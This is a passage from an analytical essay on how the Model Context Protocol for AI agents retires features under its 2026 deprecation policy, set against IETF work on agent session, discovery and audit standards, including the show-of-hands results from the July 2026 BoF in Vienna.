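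Supporting old versions can also weaken new protections. If a client applies the rule about questioning users only to servers that use the July 2026 version, a hostile server can avoid the rule by using an older version. Attackers once forced TLS connections down to weaker versions in a similar way. The client's maker could apply the rule to every server, but that would break some legitimate ones.

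A company that runs a popular client has some leverage over server developers. Anthropic lists more than 950 servers in Claude's directory and could require them to support a recent protocol version to stay listed. That would not affect the thousands of servers outside the directory, but it might cover many of the most used servers.

### The 2026 deprecation policy

Delimarsky, a maintainer, proposed a policy for retiring features in April 2026, and the maintainers have since adopted it as SEP-2596 (a SEP is a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the form in which people propose changes to MCP). Each feature is now in one of three states:

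- Active: the feature is part of the current version, and nobody plans to remove it.
- Deprecated: the feature still works, but the maintainers intend to remove it. New software should not adopt it, and existing software should move away from it.
- Removed: the feature is absent from the next version, though it stays in the text of older ones.

The maintainers may deprecate a feature if something else has replaced it, if it carries a risk that they cannot fix in place, or if too few people use it to justify the upkeep. The process then has four steps:

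1. Someone writes a proposal that explains how developers should migrate, and the core maintainers approve it.
2. The maintainers release a version that marks the feature as deprecated. The clock starts on that day, not on the day of approval.
3. Teams behind the highest-rated SDKs must mark the feature as deprecated in their code. They should also make the SDK issue a warning whenever a program uses it.
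4. After at least twelve months, the core maintainers may leave the feature out of the next version. They can also keep it for much longer.

The version of 28 July 2026 deprecated three features, including Sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model. They can be removed no earlier than 28 July 2027. According to the release candidate announcement, removing any of them would take a separate proposal, but the policy doesn't require one, so developers may get less notice than they expect.

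Delimarsky chose twelve months because it covers at least two six-month release cycles, one for the SDK teams and one for everybody else. Some maintainers were reluctant to promise longer in such a fast-moving field. On the web, browser makers took about 16 years to start blocking insecure scripts by default, and Google gave up on removing third-party cookies after five years of trying. Those figures measure how long a change took to reach users or fail, whereas twelve months is only the minimum wait before the maintainers may edit a document. No feature can complete the full process before July 2027, so the policy is still untested.

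The maintainers can shorten the wait to ninety days for an active security risk. They define this as a vulnerability that nobody can mitigate in place and that either has a published security advisory or is being exploited by attackers. Ninety days is close to the deadline Google set in December 2026 for replacing certain certificates, but site owners can renew certificates automatically, while someone has to update an MCP server by hand.

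Even the emergency procedure takes at least ninety days to remove an active feature. The feature becomes deprecated only when a new version comes out, and it can be removed only in a later version, at least ninety days afterwards. To remove it that quickly, the maintainers would have to publish two versions close together. Even then, an SDK team may keep the feature for as long as its SDK supports an older version that included it. Batching was added and removed in less time than the emergency procedure now requires.

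A speculative threat can qualify for the fast route only if someone publishes an advisory about it. Researchers who demonstrate a flaw can therefore speed up a removal before any attack, but a well-argued warning without a demonstrated vulnerability will probably have to follow the twelve-month schedule. The policy also sets a timetable only for removals, so it has none for making an optional protection, such as login, compulsory.

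### Four layers, from easiest to hardest to change

| Layer | Who has to act | What supports the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | SDK teams, then server developers | The maintainers removed batching in 84 days and changed every remote request in July 2026 |
| Authorisation | Server developers, client makers, companies that run login systems | The rules changed in four successive versions, but many servers did not follow |
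| User consent | Makers of AI applications, employers, users | One rule changed easily, but most consent depends on habits and product design |
| Tool text in the model's context | Everyone who builds agents | None of 12 popular frameworks had changed its default by July 2026, and assistants depend on combining text |

The message format could still become hard to change. The new headers let load balancers and gateways sort requests without reading their contents, which makes large services easier to run. But makers of this equipment may build products that depend on the headers' current form, as firewall makers did with the opening messages of TLS. The risk is smaller for MCP than it was for TLS, because HTTPS hides the headers from equipment unless the client's or server's owner has allowed it to decrypt them.

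Authorisation is harder to change because the maintainers do not control the login systems that companies already run. Several of the July changes adapted MCP to those systems. For example, some authorisation servers treated newly registered clients as websites and so rejected desktop programs, whose return address is on the user's own machine. Clients now have to specify which kind they are.

Requiring a login would disrupt far more. If a popular client refused every server that answers without credentials, it would cut off more than half of the registry entries that Wang and colleagues tested, although that share is a poor guide to how many people use those servers. Even if public servers were exempt, each developer would have to declare theirs public.

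The maintainers can also change consent rules in the protocol, as they did with the rule on when servers may question users. But most consent depends on the screens that AI applications show and on how many questions people will tolerate. *Agentic AI communications*, an IETF post from January 2026, raised the possibility that standard confirmations would cause prompt fatigue, in which people are asked so often that they stop paying attention.

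Some companies are now removing those questions. Anthropic lets an administrator approve a server once for a whole organisation, and employees have access from their first login without setting anything up. This saves a large company a lot of trouble, but the person whose data the agent reads no longer makes the decision. If agents turn out to need fresh approval as their tasks change, these companies will have to give up a convenience they have built on. That prediction is based on what happened with the web's defaults, because the practice is too new to have been tested on agents.

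Agents put tool text into the model's context before MCP existed, and no new version of the protocol can end the practice. The July revision made agents depend on it more by removing sessions, so servers now rely on the model to carry labels such as `basket_id` from one call to the next. The maintainers consider this "often a more powerful" method because the model can combine labels from several tools and reason about them. But applications built this way rely on one model seeing text from many servers, so the more of them there are, the more a later move to separate contexts would break.

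### The IETF's July session

MCP's maintainers are correcting a protocol already in use, while the IETF is deciding whether to write one. Competition among existing protocols gives it some room to do so. In July, the IETF (2026) described a "rush of competing, overlapping protocols", including MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol.

The IETF's plans changed during the year. Under a draft charter that Raggett (2026) quoted on a W3C mailing list in January, existing protocols such as A2A were expected to serve as a baseline. By July the proponents instead wanted to design a session layer underneath MCP and A2A. In their example, a user who has asked several agents to book a business trip says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right agent, perhaps through several companies, while the other work continues. HTTP keeps no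 memory between requests, and WebSockets cannot shut down one part of a conversation alone.

The IETF slides for the session left authorisation to the OAuth working group and the future of MCP and A2A to the Linux Foundation. On 23 July, 368 people attended the session in Vienna, which the IETF held to decide whether to form a working group. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records these shows of hands:

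| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
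| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The votes do not bind the IETF, and the minutes are a draft compiled by a co-chair with an AI tool. The answers on the group and its scope look contradictory, since the same charter contains both. Most people apparently wanted the work to start and expected to rewrite the text. The last row is more worrying, because SET also had plenty of authors but too few people willing to install it.

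Some participants doubted that the layer was needed. Maxwell Gerber asked how it would work with MCP, whose maintainers were about to remove sessions. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already managed context at scale, would rebuild on top of an IETF protocol. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already gives agents with a common objective a shared context identifier. But Jonathan Rosenberg took MCP's troubles with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was necessary.

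Stephen Farrell wanted the IETF to let others build a proof of concept before it decided which gaps to fill. He argued that the authorisation information agents would pass to one another is very complicated, and that nobody has demonstrated that agents can handle it safely. Cullen Jennings, one of the proponents, agreed that some uses may be impossible to secure reasonably with present methods. But he wanted security properties well beyond current practice, and he saw the IETF's rigour on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there.

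Farrell thinks q in the rule for a single threat is low, because nobody knows whether a protection chosen today would work. That is a strong argument against fixing the details now, but a weaker one against starting at all, since companies will connect their agents in the meantime and any later standard will have to replace what they build. Jennings's approach could set a better baseline before that happens, but a demanding design may attract even fewer implementers than the 42 who raised their hands.

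Others suggested standardising less. Brian Trammell asked for the minimum set of building blocks that agents need, and thought that a propagated identifier with simple rules might be worth standardising. Ted Hardie warned that such an identifier should not double as permission, so the token that links a request to a task should be separate from the one that authorises an action. This precaution is easy to take, and MCP servers already need a similar one for basket labels. Pamela Dingle raised the problem of how to revoke a session once the agents involved may no longer be reachable, which would be harder to fix later.

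The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are taking something like Farrell's approach to agents that use other agents. An MCP working group is building small proofs of concept before it decides whether the protocol needs an extension for them.

### Discovery, audit and the November meeting

The IETF has gone further with discovery, the step in which a program finds out which agents exist and how to reach them. *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the charter of the IETF's new DAWN working group, had been approved by 22 October 2026. It covers cases such as finding all the agents in a shop, or all those a company offers its customers.

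The charter requires the group to protect the integrity of all the discovery information that parties exchange, so that an attacker cannot alter it unnoticed. The draft that the IETF circulated in August had no such requirement. The IETF therefore added the protection before any protocol existed, though the threat had a well-known precedent in forged DNS answers. But the group may build on DNS, and few domain owners have adopted DNSSEC, so the method it chooses will matter as much as the requirement. Even with integrity protection, a shopper could receive an unaltered address for a dishonest shop's agent, and the charter puts identity management and the evaluation of trust out of scope for now. The August draft planned to submit the protocol for approval in December 2027, by which time MCP may have gone through several more versions.

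W3C's discussions began to gather pace while still at an early stage. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025) includes subject lines about a meeting of its AI Agent Protocol Community Group and a request for one more supporter to start another group, on semantic communication between agents.

The IETF scheduled a session on auditing agents at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. According to the IETF agenda, the "atp" session at the same meeting belonged to the Authenticated Transfer working group, which was discussing data repositories and a scheme for web-style addresses, and was unrelated to agent protocols.

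The audit proposal, the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, would standardise records of what agents did, under whose authority, and how their permissions changed. The IETF agenda set aside time for privacy and for the difference between logging and auditing, and barred presentations of finished solutions. Audit records would not stop an attack, but they could help people notice one sooner. The web's designers had no standard way to do this for forged requests or altered scripts.

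The records would need to identify someone who can still answer for the agent. Naveed Ihsanullah had raised this at the July session, noting that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit is worth building only if it can show who was responsible for the agent's actions. He asked whether the IETF would treat lasting ownership as a separate building block or assume that another group had covered it.
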